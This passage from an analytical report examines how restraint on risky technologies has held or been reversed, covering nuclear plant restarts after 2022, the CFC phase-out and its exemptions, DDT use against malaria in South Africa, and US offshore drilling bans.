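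Two other closed American plants have similar histories. A utility planned to close Duane Arnold in Iowa in 2020 because replacing it with wind and other cheaper sources would save customers a projected $300 million, and a storm ended its operation a few months early. Palisades in Michigan closed in 2022. *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to bring back all three plants. Technology companies have agreed to pay a premium for power from two of them, so demand from data centers is a good explanation for those two restarts. At Palisades, Michigan officials who did not want to lose jobs or electricity encouraged the new owner to reopen the plant and provided state money.

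The loans leave taxpayers carrying some of the risk that Microsoft and Google might otherwise have borne. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, objects that the money should instead go toward making the plants safer, since their designers planned for the weather of the 1970s and 1980s.

### Countries that changed course

Japan's government began pushing for more restarts in August 2022, and in 2025 it dropped its official aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. The government's most prominent success came in January 2026, when TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, restarted reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The reactor was running that June, during a global oil crisis, and by then 15 of the country's 54 pre-disaster reactors had restarted (Yamaguchi 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's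 largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*).

But higher fuel prices did not speed up the restarts. Ten of the fifteen came by the end of 2021, while gas was mostly cheap, and only five in the four and a half years after that. The early restarts were probably the easier ones. Reactor 6 passed its main safety review in 2017, but the regulator then barred TEPCO for more than two years from running the plant because of security failures, and the local governor did not agree to the restart until November 2025. Reactor 7 will be more than a year late because TEPCO has fallen behind on a required counterterrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026), a Turkish news report. Yamaguchi says that three plants, including this one, will run out of room for spent fuel in about five years.

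Belgium moved fastest. A 2003 law required it to close all seven of its reactors by 2025. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest for ten more years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out. Two more reactors still closed later that year. The repeal allowed their owner, the French company Engie, to keep running reactors but gave it no incentive to, and Engie had already planned for the closures and did not want to continue.

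The Belgian state is now trying to buy all seven of the country's reactors, including the closed ones. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides later moved the target date for a preliminary agreement to December 12. The government has also stopped the dismantling of the reactors, though critics quoted in the German newspaper MOZ's *Atomkraft* fear the takeover will cost billions.

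Italy's parliament gave final approval in September 2026 to a law that allows a return to nuclear power after two referendums against it. The Senate passed it by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, waste and construction, but does not authorize any plant or choose a site, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). Zampano's *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) lists rising demand, climate targets and the energy insecurity exposed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine among the government's reasons.

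Switzerland has not yet decided whether to lift its ban on new reactors, which voters approved in 2017 while letting existing ones keep running. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that parliament backed lifting the ban in June 2026. Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, which will take place on February 28, 2027.

The Swiss debate over the ban on new nuclear plants is mostly about winter electricity. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the country fell 6.8 terawatt-hours short of its own needs in the winter of 2025–26, about a fifth of what it used. Solar panels supplied over 2 terawatt-hours that winter. Some supporters of solar power want to keep the ban because they fear that new reactors would draw money away from renewables. They are protecting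 a newer substitute for nuclear power than the coal interests that Makarin and colleagues found defending the restraint after Chernobyl.

### Germany closed its reactors anyway

Germany had three reactors left when the gas crisis began, and the law required them to close by the end of 2022. The government postponed the deadline to April 15, 2023, and then closed them. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of respondents called the exit wrong and 34% called it right.

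The cost of restraint had risen sharply but was still small for Germany. Its last three reactors produced about 33 terawatt-hours in 2022. If they cost €30 per megawatt-hour to run, replacing them at that year's average wholesale price would have cost nearly €7 billion. At the 2023 price it would have cost about €2 billion, or 0.05% of GDP, not counting deaths from air pollution. Germany had already closed most of its reactors while substitutes were cheap, so it had less nuclear output left to replace.

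Germany also had coal. The government brought coal plants back from reserve in 2022 to save gas, and by April 2023 gas prices had fallen far below their peak. The claim about substitutes can therefore explain the German decision, but only if one emphasizes how small and brief the loss was. Belgium kept two reactors after the same shock, and no one would have predicted from energy prices alone that the two neighbors would decide so differently.

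Germany's planned closure date had made a reversal harder. In March 2022 the responsible ministries argued that new fuel would take more than a year to arrive and that the reactors were overdue for a major safety review, which their owners had been allowed to skip because the plants were due to close. Politics also mattered, because opposition to nuclear power was a founding cause of the Greens, who were in the governing coalition. However, Greens were also in the Belgian government that kept two reactors, so having them in office did not guarantee closure.

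### Taiwan's long exit and quick change of mind

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986. After returning to power in 2016, it wrote a 2025 phase-out into law. Voters struck down that provision in a 2018 referendum, but the government went ahead, since it only had to let each reactor's 40-year license expire. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025, days after the opposition majority in the legislature voted to allow 20-year extensions.

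A referendum on restarting Maanshan failed that August. About 74% of those who voted were in favor, but their 4.3 million votes fell short of the roughly 5 million required, a quarter of all eligible voters. On November 28, 2026, a broader question about abolishing the "nuclear-free homeland" policy passed with 7.4 million votes, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

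Taiwan's 2026 referendum drew more yes votes than the 2025 one because turnout was higher. The share in favor was 62%, lower than in 2025. The 2026 question shared a ballot with local elections, and 63% of eligible voters took part, compared with 30% the year before (Joule Post, *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes*, 2026). The questions also differed between the two years. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in Wu's *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), said he had barely seen the issue in the campaign.

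The ruling party's shift is better evidence. Its government began considering restarts after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), and in March 2026 the state power company Taipower submitted a plan to restart Maanshan. Gas was supposed to supply half of Taiwan's electricity after the phase-out. Liu's *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, surging fuel prices had added more than NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) to Taipower's gas costs, and business groups were asking for a faster restart.

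The referendum did not authorize a restart. The cabinet still requires assured safety, social consensus and a solution for nuclear waste. Wu reports that the plant could run again in two years.

### Why opinion and policy moved

Some of the change might have come from people forgetting Fukushima. If so, support for nuclear power should have risen gradually. In a yearly poll by the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, support for restarts rose from about 30% in 2020 to 38% in February 2022, days before the invasion of Ukraine. A year later it was 51%. Forgetting may explain the slow rise, but it's unlikely to explain a jump of 13 points in one year.

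American opinion does not fit the explanation that support for nuclear power returned because people forgot about past accidents. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who favored nuclear power fell from 57% in 2012, a year after Fukushima, to 44% in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap, and then rose to 61% by 2025. The years without an accident may still have been necessary for the recent reversals, since Italy's previous attempt to return to nuclear power failed right after Fukushima.

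Climate policy doesn't explain the timing of the first decisions very well either. In December 2021 Belgium's government still planned to close every reactor. In March 2022 it decided to keep two, though its climate targets hadn't changed. But climate policy did make coal a more expensive substitute, because European coal plants have to buy a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Permits added roughly €11 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal in 2011, when they cost about €13 a ton, and almost €70 in 2022, when they cost about €80 a ton.

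Energy security is harder to separate from price because the loss of Russian gas affected both, but the later decisions help a little. Belgium repealed its phase-out and Italy passed its law well after European gas prices had fallen from their 2022 peak, and any new Italian reactors are years away, so they cannot lower today's bills. Fear of another cutoff explains those laws better than gas prices at the time of the votes. That fear is compatible with the claim about substitutes if reliability counts as part of a substitute's quality, because gas from a supplier that may stop delivering is then a poor substitute even when it is cheap.

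The evidence therefore suggests that the change since 2022 happened mainly because the substitutes for nuclear power got worse, including by becoming less reliable. It doesn't show that prices alone determine what a country does. Germany kept to its phase-out plan against majority opinion, and Japan's reactor restarts remained slow even though its government wanted them.

### Old reactors and new ones

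A country can reverse restraint on existing reactors fairly quickly if it has not dismantled them. Taiwan's regulators were close to approving a restart less than a year and a half after the last reactor went offline, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026). But a restart is uncertain once decommissioning has begun. As of October 2026, the Associated Press knew of no commercial reactor that had restarted after that point. Palisades came closest. Its owner began loading fuel in August but paused when a fuel assembly tilted.

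Building new reactors is a much bigger undertaking than upgrading existing plants. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal to get 890 more megawatts out of existing American plants by upgrading their equipment. The two new reactors in Georgia cost more than $30 billion.

| Way of adding nuclear power | Cost or deal value, billions of dollars | Megawatts | Millions of dollars per megawatt |
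|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting Three Mile Island unit 1 | 1.6 | 835 | 1.9 |
| Upgrading existing plants | 4.3 | 890 | 4.8 |
| Building two reactors in Georgia | more than 30 | about 2,200 | more than 13 |

Three Mile Island Unit 1 already has its concrete, cooling towers and much of its equipment, and Constellation could rehire people who knew the plant. Italy has had no working reactor since 1990 and probably faces the same shortage of experienced builders that American companies faced. Its government is counting on small modular reactors, which supporters hope will be quicker to build, but no Western company has one in commercial operation. A long ban on building reactors can therefore keep limiting what a country is able to build for a decade or more after parliament repeals it.

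## Bans on CFCs and DDT, and the uses they exempted

When Germany and Japan shut down reactors, they could burn more coal and gas in existing plants. When governments agreed in 1987 to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, some of the most important uses had no ready substitute, yet the ban that followed has largely held. The pesticide DDT had a substitute that worked well at first and then failed. In both cases, the available substitutes changed a great deal after the restraint began.

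### Spray cans, refrigerators and the ozone hole

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerator makers adopted them around 1930 because the alternatives were poisonous or could catch fire. CFCs were also cheap and very stable, so companies later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and fluids for cleaning microchips.

The stability of CFCs also makes them dangerous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift intact up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

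Americans first gave up CFCs in aerosol sprays, where they were easiest to replace. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, writes that consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except in "essential uses", and aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes such bans as practically free, since people could use pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to freeze the other uses, which were harder to replace, industry blocked it.

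By 1982 the fear had faded. Members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Yet the ban stayed in force. In the model from the first section, the perceived danger H had dropped, but the cost C was so close to zero that nobody had much reason to seek repeal.

In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the danger vivid again. Sunstein puts the decline at 40% between 1957 and 1984, and the "hole" grew to the size of the United States. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists firmly attributed the loss to CFCs in March 1988.

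The treaty required rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years before they had to cut it, and they later received money to help them switch. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban products made with them, so a manufacturer could not easily avoid the limits by moving abroad. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs in 1996 and developing countries were to stop by 2010, with a few exceptions.

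### The cost as Washington saw it

The EPA estimated what the protocol would cost and bring the United States if every country joined, and if Americans carried it out alone. Sunstein reports these figures, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All countries join | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits came from better health. The EPA projected that, without controls, more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165, and that a 50% cut in CFCs would reduce that to 200,000. The estimated benefits were 170 times the costs, so they would still have exceeded the costs if the EPA had overstated them tenfold. That margin matters because a projection over almost two centuries is easy to dispute, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. The President's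 Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and its study helped settle an argument inside the Reagan administration.

Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, is less lopsided. It puts the costs from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, a ratio of about five to one. The cost averages a little over $3 billion a year, which is substantial but small relative to the world economy.

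DuPont supplied about half of the American market for CFCs, but according to Dugoua, they brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986. That year DuPont came out in favor of an international freeze. Sunstein thinks that public relations played a part and that American producers probably also saw a chance to sell new chemicals in which they had an advantage over foreign rivals. By 1990 the British producer Imperial Chemical Industries, which had influenced its government against controls, saw the same opportunity. Suppliers of the substitutes gained a reason to defend the restraint, as coal companies did after Chernobyl, but these suppliers were largely the same companies that had sold the banned product.

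The EPA's $21 billion figure was a forecast that depended on how well companies would replace CFCs, so it doesn't show whether the substitutes were cheap from the start. Sunstein reports that new technology made the actual cost even lower.

### Did the substitutes come first?

Sunstein suggests that American industry changed its position in 1986 because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. European officials suspected at the time that American companies had developed them in secret. If so, the CFC ban is a simple example of the claim about substitutes.

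Dugoua disagrees. A few manufacturers started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and the new Reagan administration seemed unlikely to force anyone to buy them.

To find out when the work resumed, Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched American patents and scientific articles for every known name of each one. There were few mentions before 1987 and many more afterward. Because research overall was growing, Dugoua compared the 14 with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, such as those that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants. The main comparison used the 28 whose patent counts had followed the trend most similar to the candidates' before the treaty. Dugoua also used synthetic control, as Poberejsky and Gex did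 for American reactors, and treated the 14 candidates as one chemical.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase | Extra articles a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate counted separately | 21 per chemical | almost 400% | 13 per chemical | more than 500% |
| All 14 counted together | 84 in total | about 135% | 49 in total | about 180% |

The smaller estimates are safer because the first method counts a patent more than once if it mentions more than one chemical, as about 40% of the patents do. Even by the smaller estimates, patenting more than doubled.

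Dugoua also checked whether companies had already invented substitutes and kept them secret. Such companies would have hurried to patent their inventions before competitors could once the treaty made them valuable, which should have produced a burst of applications in late 1987. Instead, the monthly counts rose gradually, and the effect became clear only in 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented work on candidate substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. DuPont and its competitor Allied did apply within weeks of the signing for a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, so those two probably had a head start, but most of the work came later.

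The study is better evidence that restraint led to research than that the treaty alone caused it. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop all 14 chemicals at once, so the estimates also include the effects of later amendments and probably of the 1988 finding that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Dugoua tested one rival explanation, consumer pressure, and found that patents also rose sharply for chemicals the public never encountered, such as those in industrial chillers. Another limit is that patents measure research effort, which does not always lower prices.

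A defender of the claim about substitutes can reply that the companies already knew which kinds of chemicals to consider. A good replacement had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine, which left few candidates. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had patented compounds of these kinds in the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production. Dugoua accepts all of this but points out that companies still had to learn whether the chemicals were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to adapt millions of machines to them.

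A price two to five times higher was also less alarming than it sounds. If a chemical accounts for 1% of the cost of a refrigerator and its replacement costs five times as much, the refrigerator costs 4% more. The cost of restraint depends on the price of the refrigerator, so substitutes that would have seemed poor in 1985 to someone comparing only chemical prices might have seemed adequate to someone comparing refrigerator prices.

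Even with that correction, the quality of substitutes on the day of a disaster predicts less than the claim implies. Diplomats could not agree on a full ban on CFCs in 1987. The Americans had proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans a freeze, and they compromised on a 50% cut. Three years later they agreed to eliminate CFCs. Dugoua attributes this to the modest but binding limit, which made companies innovate and so lowered the expected cost of the next limit. This is a better-documented example of a negative g in the model than the renewable energy case, because the research clearly followed the restraint.

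But restraint alone did not produce substitutes. Research on them sped up when companies both knew what to try and believed that the rules would bind them and their competitors. In 1981 they had the candidates but expected no rules. The aerosol bans were binding, but pump sprays were a good enough replacement that the bans prompted no noticeable work on the 14 chemicals. Forecasters should therefore ask what engineers think they could build in ten years if they had to, including possible alternatives to AI.

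### Inhalers and strawberries

Comparing the uses a ban exempts with those it prohibits is cleaner than comparing countries. Every use of CFCs released the same kind of chemical under the same treaty, so differences in how governments treated those uses should mostly reflect how much people needed each one and whether it had substitutes.

Pressurized asthma inhalers were the most important exemption for CFCs. The CFC carried the drug into the patient's lungs, so a replacement had to be safe to breathe several times a day for years. Companies also had to test each drug again with the new propellant. Rich countries kept allowing CFCs for inhalers after they ended nearly all other CFC production in 1996. American regulators approved the first inhaler with a substitute propellant that year, an albuterol inhaler that used HFC-134a, but they let companies sell CFC albuterol inhalers until the end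 of 2008.

Those twelve years show that one approved alternative was not enough to end the exemption. Regulators wanted several alternatives and an adequate supply before they removed the old inhalers. The new inhalers were also under patent, while cheap generic versions of the old ones existed. Companies evidently kept working on a replacement despite the exemption, presumably because they expected it to end. The most cited patent in Dugoua's collection describes an aerosol of HFC-134a and salbutamol (another name for albuterol).

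Exemptions for methyl bromide, which also destroys ozone, lasted longer. Farmers put the gas into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Rich countries were due to give it up in 2005, but they could request "critical use" exemptions if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States received permission to use more than 9,000 tonnes that year, over a third of what it had used in 1991. The amounts then shrank as growers found other fumigants and methods, and exemptions for American strawberry fields ended after 2016. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* (2019) mentions that a few countries' requests were still under review that year.

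The exemptions followed the availability of substitutes partly because diplomats had written that test into the treaty, which weakens this evidence. Growers also had a strong incentive to insist that nothing else would work. Still, governments chose the test themselves, and they might not have accepted the bans without it. Because the CFC ban spared inhalers, which had no ready substitute, it gave up little of the chemical's value and avoided a fight with patients and their doctors.

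### A banned chemical returns

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, shows what can happen when a substitute gets worse after a ban. World production should have been close to zero from 2010. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but it should have leaked more and more slowly.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen. Measurements at remote stations showed that CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast after 2012 as in the decade before. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.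 The simplest model implied that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000. Changes in stratospheric circulation could account for at most half of that increase.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that are close enough to detect pollution from particular regions. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations.

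The Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental campaign group, asked foam makers in China about their use of CFC-11. Its report *Blowing It* presents evidence that 18 companies in 10 provinces used the chemical. Traders told the agency that most of the industry did, because it was better and cheaper. The trade magazine Global Insulation (2018) reports the group's estimate that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched to CFC-11.

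Most of the CFC-11 in rigid foam stays there for years, so producers must have made far more than had escaped. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the treaty's members, thought they most likely made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* puts their total output from 2007 to 2019 at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. World production reached up to 400,000 tonnes a year at its peak in the late 1980s.

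The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists the higher price and scarcity of HCFC-141b among the likely reasons for the return to CFC-11. Many foam makers had replaced CFC-11 with HCFC-141b, which does less damage to the ozone layer but still some, so the treaty limited it too. The limits for developing countries began in 2013, and their use of HCFC-141b fell from 107,000 tonnes in 2012 to 57,000 in 2017, according to the panel's report. The panel also lists the ease of switching back as a likely reason, since a foam maker needed only minimal changes to the recipe. Small companies often buy the ingredients already mixed, so some may not have known they were using CFC-11.

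The saving was small. A company representative said HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11, according to Global Insulation. The panel saw CFC-11 offered at $2,200 a tonne. If both quotes are typical, HCFC-141b, the legal chemical, cost about 7% more. CFC-11 made up roughly 12% of a rigid foam, so using it illegally would have saved about $18 per tonne of foam. As with Fogel's wheat merchants, a small saving was apparently enough to change what many companies did, at least where enforcement was weak.

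However, the price of HCFC-141b cannot explain how the cheating began. The Ozone Secretariat dates the first undisclosed production to around 2007, when China officially stopped making CFCs for most purposes, and estimates that it amounted to 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year before 2013. Some producers apparently never stopped or soon started again. The shortage of HCFC-141b better explains why the illegal trade later grew than how it began.

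CFC-11 emissions fell almost as abruptly as they had risen. China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and introduced new controls, including laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products. In 2019 global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before 2013, and emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2017 average. The Ozone Secretariat expects only a small delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

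Enforcement probably explains much of the decline, but some of the timing doesn't fit. Emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 fell a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Inspections also found too little illegal production to account for the emissions, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* also stresses. The violators kept their production secret, and the formal ban survived. The ban was easier to enforce than the small size of many foam companies would suggest, because the gas was easy to detect in the air even though the factories were hard to find.

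### DDT and the mosquitoes that came back

DDT, an insecticide that came into wide use during the Second World War, had two very different uses. Farmers sprayed it on crops, especially cotton, and it spread through the food chain and thinned the eggshells of birds such as eagles. Health workers sprayed much smaller amounts on the inside walls of houses, where it kills or repels malaria mosquitoes for months.

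The United States banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT in 1972, ten years after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made the pesticide notorious. American use had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million, partly because insects had become resistant and newer pesticides worked better. The ban therefore cost farmers much less than it would have in 1959. But one important replacement, methyl parathion, was far more poisonous to the people who applied it, and the government delayed the ban by several months partly so that farmers could learn to handle such chemicals. The ban exempted public health uses.

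The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, made a similar distinction worldwide. It ended DDT's use in farming but lets countries spray it against disease-carrying insects where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. This rule puts the claim about substitutes into law. Its test of local availability matters because a good alternative in one country can be useless in another.

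South Africa had learned this after suffering considerable harm. It had sprayed houses with DDT since the 1940s and had driven out *Anopheles funestus*, one of the most dangerous malaria mosquitoes. In 1996 its malaria program replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides. Health officials worried about DDT in breast milk and the environment, and residents disliked the stains it left on their walls. Pyrethroids seemed to work as well without those drawbacks.

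By 1999 the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* was back in KwaZulu-Natal province, and researchers found it alive inside houses sprayed with pyrethroids. The mosquitoes were resistant to the new insecticides but not to DDT. South Africa returned to DDT in 2000.

| Year | Reported malaria cases in South Africa, approximate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 9,000 |
| 1996 | 27,000 |
| 1999 | 51,000 |
| 2000 | 65,000 |
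| 2001 | 26,000 |
| 2002 | 16,000 |

The choice of insecticide had a smaller effect than these numbers suggest. Malaria had already tripled in 1996, after heavy rain and before the change could have had much effect. The parasite's growing resistance to the standard drug must also have contributed to the rise, and KwaZulu-Natal introduced a much better drug in early 2001. Around the same time, a joint program began spraying houses across the border in southern Mozambique, where many infections originated. It used bendiocarb, an insecticide from a different chemical group, so DDT was not the only possible answer to the resistant mosquitoes. The resistant mosquitoes found in freshly sprayed houses are stronger evidence against pyrethroids than the national totals.

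South Africa's restraint on DDT lasted four years and ended when its substitute failed, as the claim predicts. But nobody could have predicted that date from the price and performance of pyrethroids in 1996, when they still killed the mosquitoes. Returning to DDT was also easier than restarting a nuclear program, because other countries still produced it, the spraying teams already knew how to apply it, and no international ban prevented its use. The return was only partial, since South Africa kept using pyrethroids in houses with plastered or painted walls, where DDT leaves visible stains, and sprayed DDT mainly in traditional mud-walled homes.

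## Offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon and Santa Barbara spills

Restraint on offshore drilling lasted for very different lengths of time after the two most famous American blowouts, although it should be easy to keep up. A region that refuses to drill can buy oil from elsewhere that works about as well, whereas the replacements for CFCs and DDT were different chemicals with drawbacks of their own. In January 1969 a well off Santa Barbara, California, released roughly 3 million gallons of oil. In April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers and releasing about forty times as much. The government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf for less than five months, but it has not sold a new lease off California since 1984.

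### The halt in the Gulf

At the end of May 2010, the Obama administration ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in more than 500 feet of water, but companies could keep pumping oil from wells they had already finished. Democracy Now!'s *US Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010) puts the number of idle rigs at 36, while other reports counted 33.

A company that ran supply ships for the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order because the government had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger. The Interior Department, which manages drilling in federal waters, issued a new order on July 12 that defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted that order on October 12, about seven weeks before it would have expired, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater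 drilling moratorium* (2010).

Salazar said he ended the halt because drilling had become safer. Companies that wanted to resume had to certify that they met new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout (Interior Department, *Salazar*, 2010). But investigators had not yet established what caused the accident, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the decision premature (NRDC, *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, 2010). The government also faced pressure to end the halt. Business leaders objected to its economic impact, a judge was considering another drilling company's challenge, and midterm elections were less than a month away (SEJ, *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban*, 2010; PBS, *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling*, 2010). Improved safety and outside pressure are both plausible explanations. But the government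 had always meant the halt to be short, so ending it seven weeks early is only weak evidence that economic pressure defeats restraint.

The interruption lasted longer than the order. Interior did not approve the first permit for the kind of well it had halted until the end of February 2011, about nine months after the halt began. Daly (2010) reported in *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* that shallow-water drilling, which the order did not cover, also suffered.

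In July 2010 Interior officials expected the drilling halt to eliminate about 23,000 jobs. A federal study in September lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary losses, mainly because rig owners had kept most of their crews while they waited. The economist Joseph Aldy later compared counties and found that employment had risen in the Louisiana parishes most dependent on oil, probably because BP and the government spent so much on the cleanup. His result reflects the combined effects of the spill and the halt, so it doesn't show that the halt alone was harmless.

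The effect on oil output is harder to isolate. The yearly figures in the table below, except those for 2025, come from *United States OCS Crude Oil and Condensate Production*, compiled by Louisiana's natural resources department (DENR). The 2025 figures are audited federal data from *Gulf production dipped in May from record high* (2026), a post on the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

| Year | Gulf, federal waters (millions of barrels) | Pacific, federal waters (millions of barrels) |
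|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 345 | 71.7 |
| 2007 | 468 | 24.6 |
| 2009 | 570 | 22.3 |
| 2010 | 563 | 21.7 |
| 2011 | 482 | 19.8 |
| 2013 | 459 | 18.6 |
| 2016 | 585 | 6.1 |
| 2019 | 693 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 656 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 709 | 4.9 |

Gulf output fell by a fifth between 2009 and 2013 and did not pass its 2009 level until 2016. The halt must have contributed, because older wells yield less each year and companies could not drill new ones to replace them. But 2009 was an unusually good year, and the Gulf had produced about as much in 2007 as it did in 2012. Even if the halt caused the entire shortfall from the 2009 level, the loss from 2011 through 2015 was about 383 million barrels, or eight months of production. Most of that oil stayed under the seabed, where companies could still extract it later.

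The Gulf has since set new production records. It produced 2.12 million barrels a day in April 2026 and just under 2 million that June, compared with an average of 1.54 million in 2010, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. Four large projects that opened in 2025 account for most of the recent growth, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

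### California's bans

California's restraint began with the 1969 spill, but it was much less continuous than people often assume.

| Year | Government | Action on new leases off California |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | State | Stopped granting them in state waters, within three miles of shore |
| 1975–1984 | Federal | Held several lease sales farther out |
| 1981 | Federal | Congress barred sales off part of the coast, then renewed and widened the ban in later years |
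| 1990 | Federal | President George H. W. Bush closed nearly all of the coast until 2000 |
| 1994 | State | Legislature made the ban in state waters permanent |
| 1998 | Federal | President Clinton extended the closure to 2012 |
| 2008 | Federal | President George W. Bush lifted the closure, and Congress let its own ban lapse |
| 2025 | Federal | President Biden closed the whole Pacific coast in January, and President Trump reopened it two weeks later |

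Oil prices explain some of these dates. The first federal pause ended in 1975, less than seven years after the spill and soon after an Arab oil embargo had made oil scarce and expensive. Congress widened its later ban during the 1980s, as oil became cheap, and dropped it in 2008, when gasoline reached $4 a gallon. Prices do not explain why Congress acted in 1981, when oil was still expensive, or why no administration put a California sale in a final leasing plan for years after the bans had lapsed. Evidently, restraint can continue even when no law requires it, out of habit or because no president wants the fight.

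The bans also did not cover leases that companies already held, just as the restraint on American nuclear power applied only to new plants. Production in federal waters off California rose after the 1969 Santa Barbara spill and peaked in 1995. Exxon's largest platforms near Santa Barbara stand on leases that the government sold in 1968.

The amount of oil California gave up is uncertain, because companies never drilled the exploratory wells that would have shown what was there. Federal geologists have estimated that the Pacific seabed holds about 10 billion barrels of undiscovered oil recoverable with existing technology, most of it off California. If half of that were worth producing and companies extracted it over fifty years, output would average 100 million barrels a year, somewhat more than the region produced in 1995.

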